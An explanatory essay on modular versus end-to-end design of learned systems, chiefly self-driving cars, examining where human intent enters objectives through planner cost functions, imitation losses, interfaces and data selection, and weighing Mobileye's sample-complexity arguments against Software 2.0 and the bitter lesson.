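# End-to-end and modular system design: where human intent enters the objective

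## Two ways to build a learned system, and where people state what they want

Modular and end-to-end design are two ways of building a system that learns from data. In a modular pipeline, engineers divide the task into parts, train or program each part for its own job, and join the parts through interfaces. An interface is the information that one part passes to the next, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. The alternative is a monolithic network, a single network that maps raw input to final output, such as camera pixels to steering commands, with no designed interface in between.

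Self-driving cars are the best-known case, and the argument there is mostly about which design drives better. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), found that the state of the art was still predominantly modular, with machine learning used more and more inside the modules. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla and the start-up Wayve advertise the simplicity of a single network, but suggests that both may play down how modular their systems are.

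The design also determines where people can state what they want. Every learned system has at least one objective, a quantity that training or planning maximizes or minimizes. A pipeline has several objectives, which people define part by part, while a monolithic network usually has one and must learn much of what people want from examples. This affects whether anyone can write down the objective, inspect it, constrain it, and correct it when it is wrong.

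### A stop sign in three steps

When a car approaches a stop sign at an empty junction, people want it to stop at the line, check for traffic, and go.

In a pipeline, perception comes first. A network takes in camera images and laser scans and outputs a description of the street: a stop sign ahead, a parked van, a cyclist on the right. People label recorded scenes to train it, and training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output. A prediction network takes that description and estimates where the van and the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Its loss compares the estimate with where they actually went. Each network therefore has its own target, and good scores on all of them do not guarantee good driving. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, criticize pipelines because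 object detection is optimized for a detection score while planning is optimized for safety and comfort.

People also choose what passes between the parts. Understanding AI notes that in early systems a programmer decided how to represent each object, so a vehicle's record might hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the programmer left something out, the planner didn't receive it.

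The planner is where the stop sign turns into a number. It generates many candidate trajectories, scores each one with a cost function (a weighted sum of penalties) and picks the cheapest. Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, use a cost of this form:

f(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory, each c is one penalty, and each w sets how much that penalty counts. Their list covers overlap with obstacles, distance to the vehicle in front, straying from the lane, speeding, jerky motion and several more. Distance travelled enters as a reward, with a minus sign, because otherwise the cheapest plan would often be to stay put. The car then carries out

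τ* = argmin f(τ), for τ in T

where T is the set of trajectories that satisfy the hard limits. A hard limit is a condition that a trajectory must meet no matter how much it would save elsewhere.

Some designers put the stop sign in f, and others put it in T. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) puts it in f. Its planner represents the stop line as a position along the lane and penalises any trajectory that overruns it. The planner first discards only trajectories that the car could not physically drive because they exceed its maximum acceleration or curvature. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which describes the planner for Baidu's open-source driving platform, calls traffic regulations a "non-negotiable hard constraint" and leaves only decisions such as whether to yield or overtake open to trade-offs.

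If the stop line has a price, the price needs a shape as well as a weight. *LookOut* (2021), another planner from the same line of work, makes the penalty for running a red light proportional to the distance of the violation and treats stop signs in a similar way. The 2019 planner squares the distance at junctions with signals. This looks like a technicality, but it changes what the car does. Suppose that progress earns r per metre, that every other term stays equal, and that the car goes d metres over the line. Under the proportional penalty the extra cost is wd − rd, so any w greater than r makes it cheapest to stop at the line. Under the squared penalty the extra cost is wd² − rd, which is lowest at d = r/(2w). However heavy the weight, the cheapest plan ends slightly past the line, unless the designer moves the stopping point back by a margin. (The 2019 planner does include safety margins.)

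The penalty is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Optimising a proxy can produce behaviour nobody wanted, such as a car that stops slightly late.

Engineers have mostly tuned the weights by hand. Sadat and colleagues, from Uber's self-driving group, reported in 2019 that this took up a very significant share of motion-planning engineers' time, because changes elsewhere kept forcing them to re-tune. Their planner learns the weights from human driving instead. The 2020 system does too, but Sadat and colleagues chose an update rule that keeps every weight above zero, so training can shrink the penalty for overrunning a stop line but can't turn it into a reward. Even in a pipeline, then, people may specify which things count and use recorded human driving to determine how much each one counts.

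### The same stop sign in one network

Now give the street to a single network. Its designers will often use imitation learning, which means training a system to reproduce recorded human actions. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training minimises

the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

where s is the situation as the sensors captured it, a is what the driver did, π(s) is what the network would do, and ℓ measures the distance between the two actions. There is no other term.

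Systems that learn a single mapping are older than most of the components in modern pipelines. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a small network that turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering direction. It learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes and drove a van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of a university campus. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from NVIDIA, returned to the idea with a much bigger network and about 72 hours of recorded driving. The network was trained on one loss, the mean squared error between its steering command and the desired one.

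A behaviour-cloning loss contains no term for stop signs, so the network learns to stop because the recorded drivers stopped, and it tends to stop the way they did. If most of them slowed to walking pace and rolled on, a habit over which Tesla had to recall software in 2022, the network lowers its loss by doing the same. It can learn this without any engineer choosing it, and there is no line of code specifying it that a reviewer could object to.

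Designers can also train the network by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The objective is then a reward function, a rule that scores the results of an agent's actions, and training searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. People do write this objective, but they tend to keep it short. Chen and colleagues found that driving research typically used simple objectives such as progress and collision avoidance, almost always in simulation, and warned that such objectives can encourage risky behaviour. At an empty junction, an objective with only those two terms does not reward stopping. Somebody has to add a term for the stop line, which raises the same questions about weight and shape again.

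### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

People use "end-to-end" to mean either a monolithic network or a way of training. In end-to-end training, the error at the final output adjusts every learned part of the system, however many parts there are. People often conflate the two meanings in public arguments.

Dragomir Anguelov, who leads work on AI foundations at the robotaxi company Waymo, separated them when he discussed the choice of architecture on a podcast, TWIML AI's *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Drago Anguelov*. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Understanding AI quotes him as saying. The phrase, on his account, describes a training strategy and leaves the architecture open. Waymo has an obvious interest in this reading, since its own current system passes error signals back through three modules. But the academic usage agrees with him. Chen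 and colleagues define an end-to-end driving system as a fully differentiable program from raw sensor data to a plan or control action, and they add that it need not be one black box. (Differentiable means that one can calculate how a small change to any internal number would change the final error, which is what training needs in order to adjust that number.)

The 2020 system from Sadat and colleagues shows how the two fit together. Its perception and prediction network produces maps of the street. For each square of ground 0.4 metres wide, and for every half-second up to five seconds ahead, the maps give the probability that a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian will be there. People chose this format and can look at the result. The planner charges a trajectory for crossing squares where something probably stands, and adds its written costs for comfort and traffic rules. The whole system then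 trains on

L = λ_S L_S + λ_M L_M

where L_S measures how far the maps are from what happened on the street, and L_M grows when the planner gives a low cost to a trajectory that is unsafe or unlike the human driver's. The planning error flows back through the maps into perception. So this system has end-to-end training, and it also has an interface that people designed, cost terms that people wrote, and hard limits.

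In a looser arrangement, designers train a network to produce auxiliary outputs, such as detected objects, besides its main one. People can inspect these outputs, but the driving doesn't have to depend on them. Sadat and colleagues criticise an earlier planner on these grounds. It shared features between detection and planning, but it could still plan without using the detections.

### Seven places where intent can enter

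We therefore can't tell from the training method where people stated what they want. We will go through the places one at a time, using the stop sign as the example.

| Place | In a modular pipeline | In a single mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Task and output | Designers choose what the whole system must produce and also what each part must produce. | Designers choose one output. If it covers steering only, the network cannot stop at a sign. |
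| Parts and interfaces | Designers decide that "stop line" is something the planner receives, and in what form. | Designers leave the internal description to training, or add auxiliary outputs. |
| Labels | Annotators mark signs and road users; designers write the rules for doubtful cases. | The driver's recorded action serves as the label, and designers may alter it. |
| Loss or reward | Designers pick a loss for each learned part and write the planner's costs, including the price of overrunning the line. | Designers pick one loss against human actions, or write one reward. |
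| Selection of data | Designers choose scenes for each part, such as more half-hidden signs for perception. | Designers choose whose driving counts, and can drop drivers who roll through. |
| Hard limits | The planner discards trajectories that break a limit. | The network has no explicit place for a limit, so designers put a check after it. |
| Test for release | Engineers test each part against its specification, then the whole car. | Engineers test the driving as a whole. |

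The check in the sixth row is a validation layer, a separate component that compares a proposed action with limits before the car carries it out. Waymo (2026) describes one that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes. Waymo calls it "AI-based", so its limits may also depend on data that somebody selected.

The contrast in the rows on labels and loss also appears in work on language models. Outcome supervision evaluates only the result, while process supervision evaluates the steps that lead to it, much as a pipeline's labels are used to evaluate what the perception module outputs before the car acts.

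Systems in the right-hand column can also involve many human decisions. Bojarski and colleagues set out to avoid human-designated features and collections of "if, then, else" rules in the NVIDIA network, but they still made many choices about its output and training data. The network put out a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, so it could not stop the car. The team kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, then raised the share of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight. They also added artificially shifted and rotated images to show the car out of position. The steering labels for these images came from an engineer's idea of a good recovery, which was to bring the car back within two seconds, and not from any driver's commands.

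The team also decided what the test would count as good driving. A simulator recorded an intervention whenever the car drifted more than a metre from the lane centre and counted each one as six seconds without autonomy, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave a score of 90%. A car that stayed near the lane centre but ran every stop sign would have scored 100%. The measure is reasonable for a lane-following prototype, but it leaves out nearly everything else people want from a car. On the road, the team likewise excluded lane changes and turns from one road to another when they reported about 98% autonomy on a typical drive.

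NVIDIA's simulator at least provided a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions affect what happens next. The steering command moved the simulated car, and the next image changed to match. Open-loop evaluation only compares outputs with a recording. It needs fewer resources and no simulator, but it treats the recorded driver's actions as the only right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that merges into a turning lane slightly later than the driver did, which counts as an error even though it may be just as good. An open-loop test also cannot show what a car does after it has overrun the line by a metre, because the recorded driver never overran it. Engineers face this choice of test with both designs. With a pipeline, fixed interfaces also let them check and update one part without securing the whole system again, although Ullrich and colleagues expect this to reach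 its limits as prediction and planning come to depend on each other.

Written objectives can also enter a system through its training data. In *QuAD* (2024), the learned planners imitate an expert program that has access to the true state and future plan of every other road user. The expert picks trajectories with hand-tuned costs for collision, headway, comfort, progress, speed and lane position, a combination that the paper calls "not flawless". A network with no cost terms of its own would still pick up the cost weights that somebody chose for the expert if it learned from such demonstrations.

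## The case for separate parts with goals that people wrote

Supporters of modular design would rather write a goal for each part of the system than convey goals through training data. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers, have developed this case further than most. They argue mainly that if people specify the important intermediate concepts, such as "vehicle" or "lane", a system may need far fewer examples to learn to drive, and its engineers may need far fewer to show that it drives safely. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the core of the argument is mathematical, so outsiders can check it.

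### The 2016 result

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, start with a system that maps an input x, such as a stretch of video, to an action. A loss function equals 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The question is how many random examples we need to be confident, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true failure rate is no higher than ε, the rate we are willing to accept. Learning theorists call this framework the PAC model, for "probably approximately correct".

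In classical theory, training a system to a failure rate of ε takes roughly VC/ε examples. VC is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of candidate systems is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. Because VC/ε is a worst-case figure, the paper also considers an easier job, in which the system is already trained and engineers only have to tell whether it fails at a rate of ε or 2ε. Even at the higher rate, they should expect the first failure only after about 1/(2ε) examples. With many fewer examples, they will probably see no failures in either case. Checking an end-to-end system therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and the paper predicts that training it will take several orders of magnitude more.

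Now split the job. One part detects vehicles anywhere in the image, and another responds to those in a dangerous position. Let z₁ be the event that the detector misses a vehicle and z₂ the event that a vehicle is in a dangerous position. The failure g that we care about needs both:

P(g) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂)

The authors then assume that P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₁), that is, the detector is no worse on dangerous vehicles than on vehicles in general. They think this is reasonable because dangerous vehicles are close and easier to see, and because rare types of vehicle turn up more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. It follows that P(g) ≤ P(z₁) × P(z₂), and engineers can measure each factor separately. If the detector misses a tractor on the verge and the car drives past safely, the miss still counts as evidence about the detector, whereas a test of the driving alone would record a success.

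The general version covers a failure that needs T events to happen together, such as a miss by the camera and a miss by the radar. The authors call an event c-approximately independent of the earlier ones if those events raise its probability by at most a factor of c. Then

P(g) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

In their example, three events have probabilities of about 10⁻⁶ and c is 1.1, which gives a bound of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their lemma, if none of the T events occurs in m examples, each has a probability of at most 4 ln(T/δ)/m. With T = 3 and δ = 0.01, about 23 million examples with none of these events are enough to show that all three probabilities are below one in a million. Checking the same failure rate end to end would take something like 10¹⁸ examples. Each further independent event multiplies the end-to-end requirement by about a million and hardly changes the modular one,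 so the gap grows exponentially with the number of events.

The last step goes from one sub-module to the whole car. If all k sub-modules work together at least half the time, then

P(system fails) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(g_k)] + P(system fails | every sub-module worked)

The authors assume that the final term is close to zero. Their example of what belongs in it is a sudden tyre explosion.

### How much rests on the assumptions

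The derivation is sound, but the result depends heavily on the factor c. If each sensor misses one vehicle in a million, and one camera miss in ten has a cause that also defeats the radar, then c is 100,000 instead of 1.1, and the probability that both miss rises from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷.

Engineers can't easily measure c either. To check that the radar fails only about once in a million camera misses, they would need around a million camera misses, and therefore about 10¹² examples, as many as a direct test of the pair would need. So the evidence for independence has to come mostly from knowledge of the sensors, for example that radar doesn't depend on daylight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say openly that they rely on prior assumptions, and those assumptions are the reason their bound can fall far below 1/m.

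The product also covers only the case where a vehicle goes unnoticed because every detector misses it. It doesn't cover false alarms, which add up across detectors if any one of them can make the car brake.

The final term matters most to the question of where intent enters, because it contains every failure in which all the parts worked correctly. Examples include a burst tyre and a car that detects an ambulance perfectly but blocks it because nobody wrote a part for making way. Measuring that term again takes on the order of 1/ε examples. Engineers can therefore use the 2016 result to check the goals they wrote down with relatively few examples, provided that the independence assumptions hold, but they can't use it to check whether they wrote down enough goals.

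Giving each part its own goal can also make a system easier to train. In a later experiment, reported in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) gave a system k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The system had to report whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. Training used only the final answer in the end-to-end version, but also used the correct slope for each image in the decomposed version. Although the end-to-end system got 20,000 training steps and the decomposed system got 2,500, the end-to-end system fell further behind as k grew, until it made no progress.

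The reason is that one wrong slope reverses the answer. Until the first network can read the slopes, the final answer provides almost no information about how to improve it. This task is close to the worst possible one for end-to-end training. In driving, by contrast, a slightly better detector will often produce slightly better driving. The paper also states that end-to-end training needs less labelling and less prior knowledge. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a similar problem in other examples, where modules trained together hampered each other's learning and sometimes caused it to break down completely.

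### Learning from the steps or from the answer alone

Since 2025, theorists have studied much the same question for language models. These models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training can use the whole chain or only the final answer.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that use an unknown rule to read the text so far and add one token, which is a word or part of a word. The system applies the rule T times, and the last token is the answer. One learner is trained on complete chains of tokens, and another only on prompts and answers. Both are tested only on the answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) settled several questions that the first paper left open. In the table, d is the VC dimension of the set of possible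 rules.

| | Learner sees whole chains | Learner sees only final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, if there are N possible rules | Proportional to log N | Also proportional to log N |
| Examples needed, if the VC dimension is d | At most d log T (Joshi and colleagues); no growth with T (Hanneke and colleagues) | Up to d × T; almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur |
| Computing time for a simple class, linear threshold rules | Polynomial | Not polynomial, under a standard hardness assumption |

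The chain can help a great deal, but it doesn't always reduce the number of examples needed. In the first row, it makes no difference to the guarantee. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the biggest advantage is perhaps computational, because the final answers may contain enough information to identify the rule, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. The slope experiment also suggests a computational advantage.

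*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the harder task of reproducing an entire chain without a mistake. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), Li has since proved that producing a long chain is no harder than producing one token in terms of the number of examples needed. The learner in that proof is far from practical.

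These results only partly support the Mobileye argument. In the language-model setting, a single rule produces every step, so a chain of 100 steps supplies 100 examples of the same rule, whereas perception, prediction and planning are different functions. Joshi and colleagues note that when each step has its own rule, the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, even if the learner sees every step. That increase is small for a pipeline with three or four parts, but the most striking result, that the number of examples need not grow with T, doesn't carry over. The theory also assumes one correct answer per prompt, but a driver often has several good options.

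How much a chain helps also depends on what is in it. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures this with a quantity called the chain-of-thought information, I. It considers every candidate rule that gets the answer wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, and the probability that each one agrees with the true rule on both the chain and the answer. I is the negative logarithm of the largest such probability. The number of examples needed then scales as d/I instead of d/ε.

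If the chain reveals nothing beyond the answer, I is about equal to ε and there is no gain. But if every rule that answers wrongly once in a thousand cases also gets an intermediate step wrong half the time, I is at least ln 2, about 0.69, and the learner needs roughly 700 times fewer examples. The tractor on the verge is an example of this, because a detector that can't recognise tractors makes mistakes whenever one is in view, while the driving goes wrong only when one is in the way.

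Sometimes judging the steps buys little. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared reinforcement learning with a reward for each step and reinforcement learning with only the total reward. They showed that a learner can estimate the missing step rewards by fitting their sum to the recorded totals. The resulting error is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

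where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded runs, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and C a measure of how well the recordings cover the situations and actions that the final system will meet. With good coverage, then, having only the total costs at most a polynomial factor in H.

This doesn't contradict the results on chains, because the learner that Jia and colleagues studied sees every state and action and lacks only the scores. Learning can be fairly easy when the steps are recorded but not graded, even if it can be very hard when they aren't recorded at all.

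*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies conditions under which rewarding only the outcome leads a model to track whether individual steps are correct. The model must predict the outcome accurately and be unable to guess it through a shortcut, and the outcome must depend closely on the steps. Driving doesn't fit the last condition well, because most missed objects never affect the drive. A reward based only on how the trip went therefore does little to teach a network about the tractor.

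Intermediate steps can also do harm when the system runs, because each step builds on the one before. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 7 × 26, which a model can split into 7 × 2, 10 × 14, 7 × 6 and 140 + 42. This lets a model that has learned only simple calculations solve a harder one, but if it gets 7 × 2 wrong, it carries the wrong number into later steps. The paper splits the total error into the error that would remain if every earlier step were right and the error that comes from building on wrong steps. The second part can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially with the number of steps, depending on how sensitive the steps are to small mistakes.

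The same risk exists in pipelines. A ten-centimetre error in a vehicle's position hardly affects a planner that reacts gradually, but it could greatly affect one that brakes only when the vehicle is inside the lane.

### Bias and variance

By 2024, Tesla was promoting its driving system as a monolithic network. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, answered with an argument based on the bias-variance trade-off. Bias, or approximation error, arises because the chosen kind of model can't fully represent reality. Variance, or generalisation error, arises because a model fits the examples it has seen and then does worse on new ones. Restricting the model tends to raise bias and lower variance.

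Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use "sensing state" to mean the description of the road that perception passes to the planner. They accept that relying on it adds bias, because it may leave something out, but argue that each subsystem then needs exponentially less data than a single network for the whole task. An end-to-end network avoids this source of bias but needs more data to reduce its variance.

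They qualify this by noting that an end-to-end network has bias too, because it must fit on the car's computer. They also cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system can have low enough bias to be safe, and write that nobody had yet shown the same for a system that relied only on ever more data.

The paper draws a parallel with ChatGPT, which began as a single language model but by 2024 would answer a question like 3456 × 3678 by writing and running a short program. The paper argues that there is no reason to learn long multiplication from examples when a calculator is available, and that the same is true of the many calculations in driving that have exact solutions. Mobileye's formal rules for safe distances follow the same philosophy. The paper also argues that an end-to-end system moves hand-written code into data preparation rather than eliminating it.

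Their argument allows a compromise in which a network trained to turn images into control also outputs the sensing state, and so learns to detect the tractor on the verge. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla does something like this, citing the road scene on its display and its purchase of 2,000 laser scanners, but they are speculating about a competitor. If the compromise works, the saving in training data comes from labelling intermediate concepts. The 2016 method of checking safety requires more, because testing the detector provides evidence about collisions only if the car acts on what the detector finds.

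### A thousand rare failures

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use an example to show how slow it might be to rely on data alone. Mobileye's target with carmakers is a mean time between failures of 10⁷ hours, where a failure means that a human has to make a critical intervention. In the example, a system has reached 10⁶ hours and needs to improve tenfold. It has 1,000 remaining ways to fail, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A million cars each drive one hour a day. Whenever a failure occurs, engineers retrain the network and remove that failure without creating a new one.

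The failure rate has to fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, which means eliminating about 900 of the 1,000 cases. The fleet drives 10⁶ hours a day, so it meets one failure a day. The authors conclude that eliminating the 900 cases will take around three years.

But the fleet meets one failure a day only at the start. When k cases remain, it meets k/1000 a day, so the next discovery takes 1000/k days on average. The expected total is

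1000/1000 + 1000/999 + … + 1000/101 ≈ 1000 × ln 10 ≈ 2,300 days

This is more than six years, about twice the published figure. Near the end, engineers wait about ten days for each new case. Each further factor of ten would take roughly another 2,300 days, as long as many cases remained.

The correction strengthens the authors' point, but the result depends heavily on numbers they chose for illustration. A fleet ten times larger would finish in about 230 days. If the same total risk came from ten cases with a probability of 10⁻⁷ each, a million cars would find nine of them in about 19 days. If it came from a million cases at 10⁻¹² each, the work would take more than 6,000 years. The authors acknowledge that nobody knows the structure of the tail and reality could be better or worse than their scenario. They also assume that each repair fixes exactly one case, but a network that learns about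 one odd vehicle may get better at others.

The advantage of a modular system is that its engineers can learn from events other than interventions. If they learned only from interventions, the wait for a system with 1,000 unknown failures would be the same. Suppose a rare vehicle appears at the roadside a hundred times as often as in the car's path, and an offline check catches the detector's misses. The wait then falls from 2,300 days to 23. Mobileye says it produces this kind of reference data automatically. The method helps with perception failures, but much less with wrong decisions about scenes the car perceived correctly.

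### When the recorded driver had a choice

The calculation assumes that a network can learn a rare case after seeing it once. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that it may need far longer. Drivers often have several good options, such as going left or right around an obstacle, but the recording shows only the one they took. Training therefore keeps pushing the network one way and then the other, even in common situations it already understands.

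In their model, 90% of the examples are of one common type, and each of these has one of two correct labels, picked by a coin toss. The remaining examples are rare and have one fixed label each. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little after each example or small batch. Consider a rare example with probability p. Over T steps, it pushes the relevant weight in the right direction about pT times. The coin tosses push the same weight at random, and their combined effect grows like √(T/d), where d is the dimension of the input. The signal stands out from the noise only when

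pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

is at least about 1, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d p²). For p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, that is a billion steps, although the example will first turn up after about a million.

The essay then assumes that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. Lower values of β mean a heavier tail. To bring the error down to ε, training then needs at least about

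1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

steps. With β = 2 the exponent is 4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much training. With β = 1.25 the exponent is 10, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much.

This extends the 2024 argument by attributing part of the difficulty to the kind of label, in addition to the rarity of the event. There may be several right answers about what a driver should do, but there is usually only one about whether a vehicle is present. Labels for intermediate concepts should therefore introduce less of this noise.

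It is less clear how widely the result applies. The paper describes information-theoretic limits, but its derivation covers only one training method. The rare examples have fixed labels, so a learner that memorised them would need to see each one only once to label it correctly. The analysis is also limited to a network with a single hidden layer. In the paper's ideal solution for that network, common examples don't activate the neurons that handle rare ones. A network near this solution would no longer pass the noise to those neurons' input weights, so the estimate depends on noise from earlier in training. The paper conjectures, but doesn't prove, that deep networks do worse. It also states that its analysis shows diminishing returns from collecting more data but doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

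### What a fixed interface leaves out

The main objection concerns the bias that Mobileye accepts. Suppose a police officer is directing traffic around a crash. If the interface records only each person's type, position and speed, an officer waving the car on and an officer holding it back are both recorded as a stationary pedestrian. The planner has to treat the two scenes alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them, and no amount of training data for the planner can fix that.

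Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer," he said. Waymo's current system still divides a scene into objects, but it learns how to represent each one. Understanding AI suspects that it represents each object as a list of numbers whose format emerges during training. Those numbers could, for example, capture the position of a pedestrian's arms. This also weakens Mobileye's use of Waymo as evidence, because the system doesn't depend only on descriptions that programmers designed.

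Waymo has nonetheless kept separate modules, partly so that engineers can test them. Engineers who know which objects are in a scene can check whether the sensor module found them. Dolgov called a monolithic design "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Waymo, which also has a design to defend, agrees with Mobileye about dividing the system into parts but doubts that people can fully specify what should pass between them.

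Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz reply that a well-engineered system can include an extra subsystem that skips the sensing state, which reduces the bias of the whole system. In the police example, a network that sees the raw images could recognise the gesture and send a recommendation to the planner.

This would restore the missing information. If the extra path can only make the car more cautious, it can stop the car when the officer raises a hand, and the written rules stay in force. But such a path can't make the car go when the officer waves it through a red light. The designers must then either let a learned path override a written rule or leave the car waiting at the light.

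## The case for learning the whole mapping: Software 2.0, the bitter lesson and Tesla's argument

Supporters of learning the whole mapping argue that people are bad at writing down how to do a task like driving, and worse at writing down the many small preferences that good driving involves. But they say people can show what they want, or recognise it when they see it. A written rule about red lights, for example, causes trouble when an officer waves a car through one. Supporters would rather let a network learn the rule and its exceptions together from examples.

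### A goal, a skeleton and a search

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, set out a general version of this argument in *Software 2.0* (2017), an essay about programming as a whole. In what he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, the program consists of the weights of a neural network, and nobody writes them, because a typical network might have millions. The programmer instead states a goal for the program's behaviour, such as reproducing a dataset of inputs and outputs or winning at Go, and chooses a network architecture, which Karpathy compared to a rough skeleton of the code. An optimiser then searches for weights that meet the goal:

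w* = argmin L(w; D), for w in W

Here D is the dataset, W is the set of weights the architecture allows, and L is the loss. People choose D, W and L, and the computer finds w*. The planner in a pipeline does a similar search, but over trajectories while the car drives, using cost functions that people wrote.

Karpathy favoured the change mainly because, for a large share of real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program. One of his cases was speech recognition, and he repeated a joke attributed to the speech researcher Fred Jelinek that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. Jang (2021) describes the older method, in which engineers cut a recording into short segments, detected the speech sounds in them, and assembled the sounds into words and the words into sentences, with a separate module for each stage. Deep learning combined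 these stages.

He also noted that when two separately trained networks have to work together, engineers can tune them as a whole by passing the error back through both. This is an argument for end-to-end training that doesn't require removing the boundary between the two networks, although people often cite the essay in support of removing it.

### The dataset as a specification

In Karpathy's analogy, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into the finished program. Engineers change the program's behaviour by editing the data. When a network fails in a rare case, they add labelled examples of that case instead of writing a fix. cs-giung's *Neural networks are Software 2.0* reproduces a version of the essay in which Karpathy wrote that "each labeled example literally programs the final system".

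A dataset, though, specifies what to do only in the recorded situations, while the sentence "stop at the line" also covers junctions that nobody has seen yet. Boykis (2017) quotes an early wording in which the programmer specifies "some constraints" on behaviour and searches for a program that satisfies them. Later copies replace "constraints" with "goal", which makes it harder to see the difficulty that many programs can satisfy the same constraints.

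Suppose five yes-or-no features of a junction could matter, such as whether there is a sign, a painted line or a waiting car. They can combine in 32 ways. If the recordings cover 20 of these combinations, and in each one the drivers either always stopped or always went, there are still no examples for the other 12. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 rules for stopping that agree with every example. Some of them ignore the sign wherever the paint has worn off. The rule the network learns depends on the architecture and the optimiser, which engineers probably chose without thinking about stop signs.

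Karpathy himself listed several drawbacks. Large networks work well, but it is very hard to tell how, so people will often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Attackers can craft inputs that fool networks. Networks can also fail in embarrassing ways, or fail silently by adopting biases from their training data, which is hard to examine when it contains millions of examples. This last drawback affects objectives most directly, because a bias can be a pattern across examples that each look acceptable.

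### What people can verify

By 2025 Karpathy was putting more weight on checking results. In November, he wrote that the best predictor of where the new kind of programming would succeed was whether someone can verify the task (quoted in Willison, 2025). If they can, a network can practise it. The environment has to be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt. According to a copy on MarketNews, he summed this up by saying that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 what they can verify. In his review of 2025, he reported that training against automatically verifiable rewards, such as those for maths and code puzzles, had become a standard new stage in building language models (also quoted in Willison, 2025).

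This greatly reduces what people need to write. To get a proof, they need only a program that checks it, without having to describe how to find it. But the checker is still an objective that somebody wrote, and training will optimise whatever it measures.

Verifiability helps to predict how well a system will pursue an objective, but a task that is easy to verify can still be a poor goal. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maths, code and "amount of time spent watching videos". Any video site can measure viewing time, and a system can practise increasing it, but many viewers wouldn't choose it as the goal.

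Driving only partly meets the conditions. A simulator makes it resettable and efficient, and a program can detect a collision, but no simple program can check whether the car braked the way its passengers would have liked. Karpathy wrote that when a task isn't verifiable, developers have to hope that the ability emerges from generalisation, or fall back on "weaker means like imitation". On his account, the network has to learn much of what makes driving good in one of these less reliable ways.

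### Knowing how to win and knowing what counts as winning

Engineers who favour a single network often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

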